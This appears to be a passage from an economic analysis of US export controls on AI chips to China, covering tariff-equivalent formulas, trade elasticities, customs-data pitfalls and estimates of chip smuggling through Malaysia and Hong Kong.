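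"Subsidy" is not meant literally here, since nobody made European machines cheaper. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese chipmakers replaced American suppliers and hurried to buy before other governments added their own controls. Chinese industrial policy was also encouraging new factories, which need the same machines. In a stricter version of the regression, which allowed China's demand for each broad product group to change every month, the increase shrank from 66% to 37% but remained statistically significant.

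Other countries' chip exports to China didn't change significantly on average, but they were about 16% higher in the month the controls began and 36% lower ten months later. Under the exact formula, these changes are equivalent to a 3% subsidy and a 9% tax, respectively.

Bonnet and colleagues give four caveats about their tax equivalents. They think their estimates understate the long-run barrier, because the data cover only a year or two after the main controls and trade usually responds more as firms have time to adjust. Companies may also react more strongly to delays and legal uncertainty than to a tax that costs the same. The calculation holds other prices and trade flows constant, although the controls probably changed them. Finally, and most seriously for AI chips, an average over all chips can hide large differences between advanced and older ones.

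### A formula with a ceiling

The simplified formula in the paper divides the percentage fall in trade by the elasticity:

tax = percentage fall ÷ e

Dividing the percentage fall in trade by the elasticity works well for small changes. With an elasticity of 5, a 1% tax reduces trade by almost 5%, so dividing a 5% fall by 5 gives nearly the right tax. But each additional 1% tax removes almost 5% of the remaining trade, which is a smaller amount each time, and this simplified formula doesn't account for that. Since trade can't fall by more than 100%, the formula can't give a tax above 20% at this elasticity, however harsh the restriction.

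| Fall in trade | Simplified formula, e = 5 | Exact formula, e = 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 21.6% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 90% | 18% | 58% |
| 99% | 19.8% | 151% |
| 100% | 20% | no finite tax |

For increases in trade, the formula instead overstates the equivalent subsidy. If exports grew sixfold, it would give a subsidy of 100%, which would make the goods free, whereas the exact formula gives 30%.

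The correction raises the paper's main estimate only slightly, from 4.3% to 5.0%, but it matters a lot when applying the same method to a single banned chip. An analyst who looked only at the B300 and found that legal exports had stopped would report a tariff equivalent of 20% with the simplified formula, even though a 20% tax would have left about 40% of the trade in place.

### A ban on one-fifth of the trade

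The main problem is that customs codes mix controlled and uncontrolled goods, and a better formula can't fix that. Suppose controlled chips make up 21.6% of US exports under a code, and the government bans them completely while sales of everything else stay the same. Exports under the code fall by 21.6%, and the simplified formula gives a tax of 4.3%, the same as the published figure. The 4.3% reflects the controlled chips' share of the trade, even though no tax, however high, is equivalent to banning them.

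The estimate would hardly change if the barrier were lower, because a tax well short of a ban would still remove nearly all the controlled trade. With the same share and an elasticity of 5, a 100% tax on the controlled chips would remove 97% of their sales. Exports under the code would fall by 20.9%, and the exact formula would give an average tax of 4.8%. A 400% tax would give 5.0%, the same as a complete ban.

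The calculation also works in reverse. The next table shows what tax on controlled chips would have caused the 21.6% fall if the whole fall came from those chips.

| Controlled chips as a share of exports | Fall in controlled exports | Equivalent tax on controlled chips, e = 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 21.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 43% | 12% |
| 30% | 72% | 29% |
| 25% | 86% | 49% |
| 22% | 98% | 123% |
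| 21.6% | 100% | no finite tax |

An analyst therefore needs to know the controlled share very accurately to convert the published estimate into a barrier on controlled chips. Changing the share from 25% to 22% more than doubles the estimated barrier, and trade statistics don't include the share.

Substitution makes the dilution worse. If buyers replace some of the banned chips with legal ones under the same code, exports of the legal chips rise and hide part of the loss. With a controlled share of 21.6%, a 10% rise in legal sales would reduce the estimated tax from 5% to 3%, and a 28% rise would reduce it to zero.

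The Joint Research Centre study uses especially broad product codes. Only five of its 13 codes for chips and finished products cover integrated circuits or their parts. The others cover products such as diodes, transistors and electrical switches, and one combines LEDs with solar cells. At least six of the 11 codes the study treats as controlled must therefore cover something other than integrated circuits. The list also leaves out headings 8471 and 8473, which cover complete computers and computer parts, so the study wouldn't count a server full of Nvidia chips.

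UNCTAD advises researchers to estimate a gravity model at the level of detail that the policy targets. Kim and Cho tried to do this by matching Korean codes to the US control list. They also ran the regression without the matching, which gives a direct test of dilution. The estimated fall in memory exports to China after October 2022 is 25% without the matching and 32% with it. At an elasticity of 5, these declines are equivalent to taxes of 5.9% and 8.0%.

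For semiconductors as a whole, though, matching made the fall slightly smaller. Kim and Cho point out that about 92% of Korea's semiconductor exports to China have a number on the US list, so matching doesn't narrow the group much. A chip with a number on the list isn't necessarily one that China can't buy. Because there is no Korean code for the AI-chip entries, even the matched data can't isolate the barrier on AI chips.

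### Two studies that compare different things

Hayakawa used a larger set of countries and products, covering monthly exports from 36 countries to 190 destinations between January 2018 and September 2023. The full data set would have had more than 300 million observations, too many for his computers to run a Poisson regression. He therefore used least squares on the roughly 27 million flows above zero. Kim and Cho also used least squares, but only on Korean exports, from January 2018 to March 2024.

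The next table compares their results with one from Bonnet and colleagues. The taxes come from applying the exact formula, with an elasticity of 5, to the change in value. "n.s." marks changes that are not statistically significant.

| Exports to China | Controls | Study | Value | Quantity | Equivalent tax |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US processors | October 2022 | Hayakawa | −64% | −56% | 23% |
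| Taiwan, code used for GPUs | August 2022 | Hayakawa | +26% | +40% | −5% |
| Korean memory chips | August 2020 | Hayakawa | −39% | −29% (n.s.) | 10% |
| Korean memory chips | August 2020 | Kim and Cho | +33% | +44% | −6% |
| Korean memory chips | October 2022 | Hayakawa | −31% | −4% (n.s.) | 8% |
| Korean memory chips | October 2022 | Kim and Cho | −32% | +1% (n.s.) | 8% |
| US chipmaking equipment | October 2022 | Hayakawa | −63% | −39% | 22% |
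| US chipmaking equipment | All waves | Bonnet and colleagues | +19% (n.s.) | not reported | −3% |

Hayakawa found that US processor exports fell about twice as much in value as exports of other US chips. The other three kinds fell by 30% to 35%, close to the average of 36% that Bonnet and colleagues found with least squares. An average over many product codes hides this difference. Even the 23% figure is an average over all processors, including many that the controls never covered.

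Taiwan made the chips that the August 2022 controls targeted, yet its exports under the code Hayakawa uses for GPUs rose. Expressed as a tax equivalent, that increase implies the controls were a subsidy of about 5%, which looks absurd. Hayakawa attributes the increase to growing demand for AI, which Nvidia's slower, still legal chips helped to meet.

The two studies of Korean memory chips agree closely for October 2022, which is reassuring because their data and methods differ. For August 2020, they disagree even about the direction, perhaps because they compare different things.

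Kim and Cho have data only on Korea, so they compare its sales to China with its sales to other countries. If Chinese companies bought more memory chips from everyone in late 2020, Kim and Cho would attribute the increase to the controls. Hayakawa's data include many exporters, so he can add a fixed effect for each importer, product and month. This removes the effect of any change in China's total demand for memory chips, so his estimate shows how Korea did compared with China's other suppliers.

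The same difference could explain the conflicting results on US equipment. China bought far more chipmaking machines from other countries, so steady US exports would look like a large fall relative to competitors' exports. Bonnet and colleagues estimated US exports alone and found no fall compared with US sales elsewhere. With only one exporter, a fixed effect for each importer, product and month would absorb the effect of the controls. The two studies also cover different periods and equipment codes, so the comparison group may not fully explain the conflict.

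Gravity theory favours Hayakawa's comparison for estimating a tariff equivalent. A tax on US machines matters to buyers because it raises the machines' price relative to others, and UNCTAD recommends fixed effects like his for any model that combines several products. But when Chinese buyers replace US machines with Japanese ones, US exports fall while Japanese exports rise, and Hayakawa acknowledges that comparing the two can exaggerate the effect on US exports. His fixed effects would also remove from the estimate any barrier that applied equally to every supplier, which is close to what the Foreign Direct Product Rule was meant to create for advanced chips.

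### Where a small figure is the right one

Gravity estimates do show that recorded trade changed. After October 2022, US processor exports to China fell to less than half the level predicted by the fixed effects, and Korean memory exports fell about a third below it. A small rise in costs for a few exporters could hardly have caused that. If the controls caused the fall and the elasticity is about right, the average tax is a minimum for the barrier on the controlled chips, because taking unaffected goods out of the average can only raise it.

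The gravity studies measure the trade that one exporter lost, and the buyer may have found another supplier, so the tax equivalent they estimate is not a lower bound on the denial wedge. China's total imports of chipmaking equipment nearly doubled in the year to December 2023, while the United States lost market share. A tax equivalent for US machines is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese chipmakers paid for machines in general, and the same is true of chips.

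The average is useful in a model that treats semiconductors as a single industry. With an elasticity of 5, a 5% tax in such a model reproduces a 21.6% fall in US chip exports to China. Using the 400% from the B300 resale quotes instead would remove 99.97% of those exports, including diodes and ordinary memory chips that American companies still sell to China every month.

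## How easily buyers can substitute other chips

The 21.6% fall in US chip exports is equivalent to a tax of about 5% if the trade elasticity is 5. The equivalent tax would be 38% with an elasticity of 0.76, a published value for traded goods in general, and 1.5% with an elasticity of 16.46, a published value for semiconductors.

### Another country, another chip or less computing

If an Nvidia chip becomes more expensive in China, a buyer can look for the same product from another country, do less computing, or switch to a different chip, such as an older Nvidia model or an Ascend AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei. Each response has its own elasticity.

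| Elasticity | What it measures | What an analyst needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Trade elasticity (e) | How much one country's sales fall when its product becomes more expensive than the same product from elsewhere | Converting an exporter's lost trade into a tax |
| Substitution elasticity between chips (s) | How far buyers shift from one chip to another when their relative price changes | Converting the loss of a chip into a rise in the cost of computing |
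| Demand elasticity for computing (d) | How much less computing buyers do when all of it becomes more expensive | Converting a shortage of computing into a shadow price |

For standard memory chips, e is probably high, because several countries make nearly the same product. But e is less meaningful for Nvidia chips. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so a Chinese buyer who can't get one has to consider a different chip.

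A Chinese company that replaces an Nvidia chip with an Ascend is switching from an import to a domestic product, which may also be harder than switching between foreign suppliers. *Product-Level Trade Elasticities* (Fontagné, Guimbard and Orefice, 2020) cites earlier work on US data which found that, for a quarter of goods, buyers substitute less readily between domestic and imported versions than between imports from different countries.

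The demand elasticity matters when buyers can't make up the shortfall from any source:

rise in price = (computing wanted ÷ computing available)^(1/d) − 1

If Chinese companies can get only half the computing they want, the price rises by 300% when d is 0.5, by 100% when it is 1 and by 41% when it is 2. Gravity models like Hayakawa's can't be used to estimate d, because they remove changes in a country's total demand.

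### Where the benchmark of 5 comes from

Bonnet and colleagues took their elasticity of 5 from Caliendo and Parro (2015) and Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2014). They added 3 and 7 themselves to test how much the choice matters. An elasticity of 5 is reasonable as a typical value. According to Fontagné and colleagues, a 2014 review by Head and Mayer found a median of 5.03 across 435 estimates from 32 papers.

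But the estimates in that review had a standard deviation of 9.3, nearly twice the median. Caliendo and Parro's results range from 0.49 for cars to 69 for petroleum. A 21.6% fall is equivalent to a 64% tax at the low end of that range and a 0.4% tax at the high end, so an average for manufacturing is a poor guide to any one product.

AI chips probably belong towards the lower end of the range of elasticities, because they differ in design, memory and software. Fontagné and colleagues found an average elasticity of about 23 for mineral products, which are much the same wherever they come from, and under 5 for footwear, which differs from one maker to the next. Bonnet and colleagues accept that advanced chips with few substitutes may have an elasticity below 5, which would make the tax equivalents they calculated too low.

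### Estimating an elasticity from tariffs

Suppose a country charges a 10% tariff on Indian trousers and none on Chinese ones, while other countries charge the same tariff on both. If the ratio of Indian to Chinese trouser sales is 38% lower in that country than elsewhere, the elasticity is 5, because 1.10 raised to the power of −5 is about 0.62.

Fontagné and colleagues did this for 5,050 six-digit customs codes, with a separate Poisson regression for each:

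imports = exp(exporter–year effect + importer–year effect + β × log(1 + tariff) + controls)

The regression controls for distance, a common border, a common language and colonial ties. The data cover 189 exporters and 152 importers in six years between 2001 and 2016. For trade values that exclude the tariff, as most customs values do, the elasticity is −β. The published data set gives 1 + β instead, because many trade models count the tariff as part of the buyer's spending. An analyst who finds −4 in the data set should therefore use 5 to convert a fall in customs values into a tariff equivalent.

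The method works only if a country charges different tariffs on the same product from different exporters. If every exporter faces the same rate, the importer–year effect absorbs it. This is a serious problem for chips and computers, because members of the Information Technology Agreement, including China, admit most of them duty-free from all World Trade Organization members. Nearly all the useful variation must come from countries outside the agreement, whose buyers may not respond as a Chinese data centre would. Across all products, Fontagné and colleagues found an average elasticity of about 8 for richer importers and 5.7 for poorer ones.

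In their data, chips and computers fall under machinery and electrical goods, a section of the customs code where tariffs vary less than in almost any other. This leaves little variation to base an estimate on, and for 21 of the section's 769 codes there is too little to give any estimate.

The section's average elasticity also depends on which estimates are included. It is 7.98 in the 2020 paper, which keeps only statistically significant estimates. *A new dataset on product-level trade elasticities* (Fontagné, Guimbard and Orefice, 2022) also includes imprecise estimates and reports an average of 6.08 and a median of 4.74. Dropping insignificant estimates tends to raise the average because low elasticities are harder to distinguish from zero.

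The data set covers codes under both 8542 (integrated circuits) and 8471 (computers). According to *Product Level Trade Elasticities*, a web page by CEPII, the French institute that hosts the data, the data set replaces any six-digit estimate that is positive or not significant at the 1% level with the average for its four-digit heading. In the 2020 paper, only 61% of estimates passed that significance test. So the figure listed for processors may be an average that includes memory chips and amplifiers, and the figure for servers may include laptops. The data set flags each replacement, and the project page, *Tariff-based product-level Trade Elasticity* (2022), provides the original coefficients and standard errors.

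Even a precise figure for either heading would describe the market only up to 2016, four years before Nvidia launched the A100. It would also measure switching between countries, whereas a Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia has to switch between chips.

Product-level elasticities have some predictive value. They helped predict which of Chile's imports from the United States would grow fastest after Chile cut its tariffs on US goods in 2004, while a single average elasticity did not. But the test covered only 199 products and left out those whose imports had fallen, which may have made the method look more accurate than it is.

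### Elasticities that grow with time

*The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) suggests that most of these values are too high. A government may set a low tariff on a product because its citizens already like buying it from a particular country, so low tariffs can coincide with high trade without causing it. In the paper's data, a conventional regression gives an elasticity of about 7. Adding an effect for each pair of countries, which removes lasting preferences of this kind, reduces the estimate to 1.4.

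Fontagné and colleagues left such effects out of their main estimates. Adding them made 3,548 of the 5,050 elasticities statistically insignificant. Researchers studying a single product must therefore often choose between an estimate that may be biased and one that is too imprecise to use.

Boehm and colleagues avoided the problem by using a World Trade Organization rule that requires each member to charge all other members the same standard tariff, except those it has a trade agreement with. A member that changes this tariff may be reacting to its main suppliers, but is unlikely to be reacting to minor ones. They therefore compared minor suppliers with countries whose trade agreements shielded them from the change, using about two decades of data on more than 5,000 products.

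The estimated elasticity was 0.76 in the first year, 1.24 after five years and 2.12 after ten. The long-run estimate is about 2, with a range from 0.75 to 5 across broad product groups. Funke and Wende's 400% tariff implies an elasticity of 1, which looks low compared with the usual benchmark but falls between the one-year and long-run values.

These results also point to a mismatch in Bonnet and colleagues' calculation, which divides a fall in trade over a year or two by an elasticity that economists usually treat as long-run. With the one-year elasticity of 0.76, the 21.6% fall is equivalent to a 38% tax. If a barrier of that size stayed in place and the long-run elasticity were 2, the fall would eventually reach 47% without any change in the rules.

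Buyers may not respond to a licence requirement as they would to a tariff. *The International Elasticity Puzzle Is Worse Than You Think* (Fontagné, Martin and Orefice, 2017) found that the elasticity of French firms' exports was around 5 for changes in the firms' own prices, around 2 for changes in tariffs and around 0.6 for changes in exchange rates. In standard models, all three should be equal.

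### An estimate for semiconductors

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates elasticities for chip manufacturing without using tariffs. Its data come from 17,089 survey responses between 2004 and 2019 by companies that design chips and pay a factory, called a foundry, to make them. The responses give the price, quantity and technical features of the silicon wafers each company ordered, and the country of the foundry.

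A high price can reflect high quality, so comparing prices with orders would be misleading. Goldberg and colleagues used local wages and each country's past output to isolate price differences unrelated to quality. They reasoned that experience lowers a foundry's costs but doesn't in itself make its wafers more attractive. That assumption could fail if experienced foundries also deliver better wafers, although the model controls for several technical features and for lasting differences between suppliers.

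The estimated elasticity of substitution is 16.46 between countries supplying the same technology and 7.01 between technologies, which are defined by wafer size and circuit line width. The first estimate is fairly precise, but the second has a 95% range of about 1.7 to 12.3.

Both figures describe the orders that chip designers such as Nvidia place with foundries, not how readily a Chinese AI company would replace an Nvidia chip with an Ascend. The 16.46 measures how readily a designer would move an order from a foundry in one country to a similar foundry in another. The elasticity between two AI chips made with the same technology is probably much lower, because the chips can still differ in design and software. The 7.01 is closer to a data centre's choice between an older and a newer chip.

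The next table uses the exact formula to convert the 21.6% fall into a tariff equivalent for each of these elasticities. The Fontagné value is 5.74, which is the median (4.74) plus 1, because Bonnet and colleagues measured exports without the tax.

| Elasticity | Source | Equivalent tax |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.76 | Boehm and colleagues, first year | 38% |
| 2 | Boehm and colleagues, long run | 13% |
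| 5 | Usual benchmark | 5.0% |
| 5.74 | Fontagné and colleagues, median for machinery and electrical goods | 4.3% |
| 7.01 | Goldberg and colleagues, between technologies | 3.5% |
| 16.46 | Goldberg and colleagues, between countries | 1.5% |

The values from Boehm and colleagues are best suited to a fall measured over a year or two. Because they are averages over all kinds of goods, 13% to 38% is a rough range, not an estimate for chips.

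Goldberg and colleagues also find that a foundry's costs fall by about 22% each time its experience doubles. If the controls send Chinese buyers to domestic chips, the foundries that make those chips gain experience faster, and the cost of switching should fall. But foundries also learn from production in other countries, and Goldberg and colleagues point out that companies can cut a country off from advanced technology, which would slow this learning from abroad.

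### The cost of losing a chip altogether

The missing-trade formula gives no finite tax for a complete ban. Economist Robert Feenstra's 1994 method avoids this problem by measuring how much the ban raises the overall cost of computing.

It starts from a cost index for buyers who switch between chips with a constant substitution elasticity s:

cost = (sum over all chips of b × price^(1 − s))^(1/(1 − s))

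Here b reflects how useful buyers find each chip. In this model, a chip's share of spending is its own term divided by the whole sum. A ban removes some of the terms, so the sum shrinks to the share of spending that used to go to the remaining chips. The rise in cost follows directly:

new cost ÷ old cost = (remaining chips' former share of spending)^(−1/(s − 1))

If the banned chips made up 80% of spending before the ban, the other chips' share was 0.2. With an elasticity of substitution (s) of 2, the ban makes computing cost five times as much.

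| Banned chips' former share of spending | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 56% | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 300% | 100% | 26% | 15% |
| 80% | 2,400% | 400% | 71% | 38% |

This comes closer to a denial wedge than a tax on the banned chip does, because it covers all the chips a company might use. It also allows for smuggling. Suppose the banned chips had 80% of spending and are still available, but at five times the old price. Their terms in the sum shrink instead of disappearing:

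new cost ÷ old cost = (0.2 + 0.8 × 5^(1 − s))^(−1/(s − 1))

The cost of computing then rises by 178% if s is 2, by 69% if s is 4 and by 38% if s is 6. When buyers have good alternatives, access to smuggled chips at five times the price hardly helps them, so the cost of computing is almost the same as under a complete ban.

Purchases of smuggled chips could help estimate s. In the same model, at five times the old price, the banned chips would still take 44% of spending if s were 2, but only 3% if it were 4. Large purchases at such prices would therefore suggest that buyers have poor alternatives.

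### Where the method fails for AI chips

The formula assumes that s is the same for all buyers and at all prices, which is unlikely because of software. A company whose programs run only on Nvidia chips can't use an Ascend until it has rewritten them, after which it may switch easily. If rewriting costs $10 million, that adds 1% to a computing budget of $1 billion but 100% to a budget of $10 million. If s is 1 or less, the formula also implies that the banned chips are indispensable and that the cost of losing them is infinite.

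It also assumes that buyers can get as many of the remaining chips as they want at the old price. If Chinese manufacturers can't expand production quickly, that price will rise, and the analyst has to multiply the two effects. With s at 4 and a former share of 80%, losing the banned chips raises costs by 71%. If the remaining chips also become 50% more expensive, the total rise is 156%:

1.71 × 1.5 = 2.56

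A shortage of alternatives also makes buyers less sensitive to the price of the controlled chip. If the controlled chip has a share h of spending and other chips are available at fixed prices, its own elasticity is

(1 − h) × s + h × d

But if the supply of other chips is fixed, the elasticity is

1 ÷ [(1 − h) ÷ s + h ÷ d]

Goldberg and colleagues use the second version for foundries that compete by choosing how much to produce. If h is 80%, s is 4 and d is 0.5, the first version gives 1.2 and the second about 0.6. Cutting the supply of controlled chips by 1% would then raise their price by about 0.8% under the first version and 1.7% under the second.

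The former share of spending is also hard to find. The B300 came out after the controls began, so it has never had a legal share of the Chinese market. An analyst could use its share in another country, but buyers there choose from different alternatives.

Small errors in the share matter most when the chips are close substitutes and one is clearly better value. Suppose a Chinese chip costs twice as much as an Nvidia one for the same work, and s is 21. Before a ban, the Chinese chip would have had only about one-millionth (2⁻²⁰) of spending. The formula then correctly gives a 100% rise in cost, but only if the analyst knows both that tiny share and the exact value of s. Comparing the two chips' cost per unit of effective compute would be far easier.

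### Testing the price and trade figures against each other

If the resale price and the fall in exports described the same goods, one elasticity should connect them. With an elasticity of 5, a fivefold price would remove 99.97% of trade. US chip exports to China fell by 21.6%. To get that fall from a fivefold price, the elasticity would have to be

−log(0.784) ÷ log(5) = 0.15

This is far below all the elasticities above. Even the 0.49 that Caliendo and Parro found for cars would mean a 55% fall, and the one-year figure from Boehm and colleagues a 71% fall.

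The dates also differ, because the export data end in August 2024 and the fivefold price is from November 2026. The gap for a B300 server in late 2025 was about 17%, and with that gap a 21.6% fall would imply an elasticity of about 1.5. That value is plausible, but the match would be a coincidence, because the B300 price is for a complete server and the customs codes Bonnet and colleagues used don't cover servers.

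Treating the goods separately removes the contradiction. Suppose controlled chips make up 20% of the trade, the elasticity is 5, and the controlled chips become five times as expensive. This looks like a tax of only 4.6% on the trade as a whole, while a reporter who asks resellers about the controlled chip will find a price gap of 400%, and both figures are right. The cost of computing rises by 69% for a Chinese company that used to spend 80% of its computing budget on the controlled chips and for which s is 4.

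## Chips and computing that trade records do not show

Customs records often miss trade in AI chips, although estimates from missing trade assume that they capture whatever trade remains. Most Nvidia chips never pass through the United States, many cross borders inside servers, smugglers hide some of them, and Chinese companies that rent computing abroad use chips without importing them. An estimate of the tariff equivalent can be too low if the records never included the trade that the controls stopped, or too high if they omit computing that China still gets.

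### Chips that never were US exports

A study of US exports can detect only the loss of goods that the United States used to export. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, the controls can stop a sale to China without changing US exports. The 21.6% fall that Bonnet and colleagues found in US chip exports therefore consists mostly of lost sales of other chips.

Some of those exports may not have been for Chinese users. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, points out that American factories send many unfinished chips abroad for packaging and then import them again. Packaging encloses the silicon and connects it to other parts, and China does a large share of the world's packaging. If an American company moved that work from China to Malaysia, US exports to China would fall even if Chinese buyers received as many chips as before.

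### Chips inside servers

Customs officers record finished products, not the parts inside them. Miller estimates that about $50 billion of chips a year, net of exports, enter the United States inside phones, cars and other goods. That is more than the $40 billion the country records as chip imports.

The United States has a ten-digit trade code for GPUs, but imports under it are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, according to *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by four Federal Reserve Board economists (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026). The likely reason is that most GPUs arrive on boards or in servers. The economists therefore add up imports under three other codes: 8471.50 for servers, 8471.80 for the boards that hold Nvidia's chips and link them, and 8473.30 for graphics cards and other parts.

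Adding the codes together also helps because countries disagree about which code applies. The table compares US and Taiwanese records of the same trade, in billions of dollars, using monthly figures from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026).

| Taiwan to the United States | July 2024, US record | July 2024, Taiwan record | July 2025, US record | July 2025, Taiwan record |
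|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8471.50, servers | 1.85 | 1.72 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| 8471.80, boards | 0.39 | 4.41 | 1.02 | 4.63 |
| 8473.30, cards and parts | 4.45 | 0.60 | 2.96 | 4.79 |
| Total | 6.69 | 6.73 | 12.92 | 13.28 |

In July 2024 the Taiwanese and US totals differed by less than 1%, but Taiwan recorded 11 times as much under code 8471.80 as the United States did. Most of that was probably the same hardware that US officers recorded under 8473.30. A year later, the US figures had shifted towards 8471.50. A researcher who studied one code at a time could easily mistake such a shift for the effect of a policy.

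Bonnet and colleagues' codes leave out all three. With them included, China and Hong Kong imported $57.6 billion of these goods in 2023 and $98.1 billion in 2024, the first full year after the United States tightened its controls. Their imports rose 70%, compared with 54% for the rest of the world. At an elasticity of 5, the difference is equivalent to a subsidy of about 2% rather than a tariff.

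The controls didn't subsidise imports. Nvidia's H20 was legal throughout 2024, and Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth before the ban in April 2025. The three codes also cover ordinary computer parts, which dilutes any effect of the controls in the data. If the total adds Chinese and Hong Kong imports together, it counts a server twice when it enters Hong Kong and then goes on to the mainland.

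### Mirror statistics and Hong Kong

Most shipments leave two records, one in the exporting country and one in the importing country. Economists call a comparison of the two "mirror statistics", and a large mismatch can be a sign of hidden trade:

mirror gap = (importer's figure ÷ exporter's figure) − 1

A small gap is normal, because the importer's figure usually includes freight and insurance and the exporter's doesn't. Goods that leave in December may also arrive in January.

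The gap for servers from Malaysia is far too large for that. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, more than six times the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded.

The missing servers appear in Chinese records. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia. Hayakawa's study and the one by Bonnet and colleagues both used exporters' records, so their method would miss such trade. A study based on China's import records would find some of it.

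A mirror gap doesn't prove smuggling, though. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reports a record difference in 2025 between China's reported exports to the United States and the arrivals recorded by US customs. One suspected cause is fraud to avoid US tariffs, which has nothing to do with chips. Gaps can also cancel out over time. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, puts the cumulative gap in the same trade at only 1.3% for 2018 to 2024, but warns that this total hides a break in the pattern.

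Re-exports through Hong Kong can create a gap between US and Chinese trade records even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose US firms ship chips worth 60 directly to mainland China and chips worth 40 to Hong Kong, where traders resell chips worth 36 to the mainland. US customs records exports of 60 to China. Chinese customs records imports by country of origin, so it counts 96 from the United States, which makes the mirror gap 60%.

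Hayakawa avoids this by treating China and Hong Kong as one destination. Ignoring freight, traders' markups and the little that Hong Kong sends elsewhere, the two sets of records should then agree:

US exports to China and Hong Kong ≈ China's imports from the US + Hong Kong's imports from the US − Hong Kong's re-exports of US goods to China

In the example, both sides equal 100, because 60 + 40 = 96 + 40 − 36. Hayakawa uses the left side, partly because his database has no Hong Kong re-export figures after 2022. He loses little accuracy by assuming that everything sent to Hong Kong is for China. Over 90% of Hong Kong's re-exports of US goods go to the mainland, and Taiwan, the next-largest destination, gets 2% to 3%. US export law has also treated goods sent to Hong Kong as going to China since December 2020.

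It may fit restricted chips less well. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell such chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

Merging Malaysia with China in the same way would be a mistake, because Malaysia has large data centres of its own. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, according to Taiwanese government figures reported in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Taiwan's records can't show how many of those chips stayed in Malaysia.

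### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025 (90% range). The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second.

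Smuggled chips leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach buyers in China. Epoch AI makes a separate estimate of the total smuggled at each of these two points.

On the supply side, it listed allegations from court cases and press investigations that add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

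Neither case proves that all these chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment says so explicitly for only $510 million of servers, although it also alleges that most of the rest went there. Nobody has shown where Megaspeed's missing chips are. Epoch AI allows for this by repeating its calculation many times with random values for each unknown, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The value of Supermicro servers that reached China varies between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and the number of Megaspeed chips between zero and 50,000. Leaving aside a further discount for inaccurate reports, the calculation is

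smuggled compute = compute in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. If 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate, 600,000 at 25% and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's own result from the supply end is very similar, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

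For the Chinese end, it multiplies the number of resellers by the number of chips each one sells:

smuggled chips = resellers × chips per reseller ÷ share of smuggled chips sold through resellers

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 resellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger volumes from April to July 2025, when the H20 was banned and one reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. It also assumes that resellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips. This approach gives a median estimate of 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

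Epoch AI then takes a weighted average of random draws from the two models, with more weight on the supply end. Averaging narrows the range, because a high draw from one model is often paired with a low draw from the other. That is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but the two models rely on some of the same evidence. For example, the Financial Times found Supermicro servers on sale in China, and some of them may be the ones in the indictment. The published range is therefore probably too narrow.

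Earlier estimates give only limited support for Epoch AI's estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published an estimate for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. Together they give a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's reseller model draws on the think tank's estimate, so the three aren't independent. They also differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the powerful Blackwell generation.

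The Malaysian trade gap is a more useful check because it doesn't depend on journalists or on a detection rate. The servers missing from Malaysia's records are worth $3.2 billion, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's ratio of value to computing power. That is over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Adding this figure to the known cases could count some servers twice.

Better evidence about detection would change the estimate most. Proof that Megaspeed's chips never went to China would lower it, and another case as large as Supermicro's would probably raise it. The estimate stops at the end of 2025, before resale prices rose sharply, so it can't show whether smuggling fell in 2026.

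### What the documents establish

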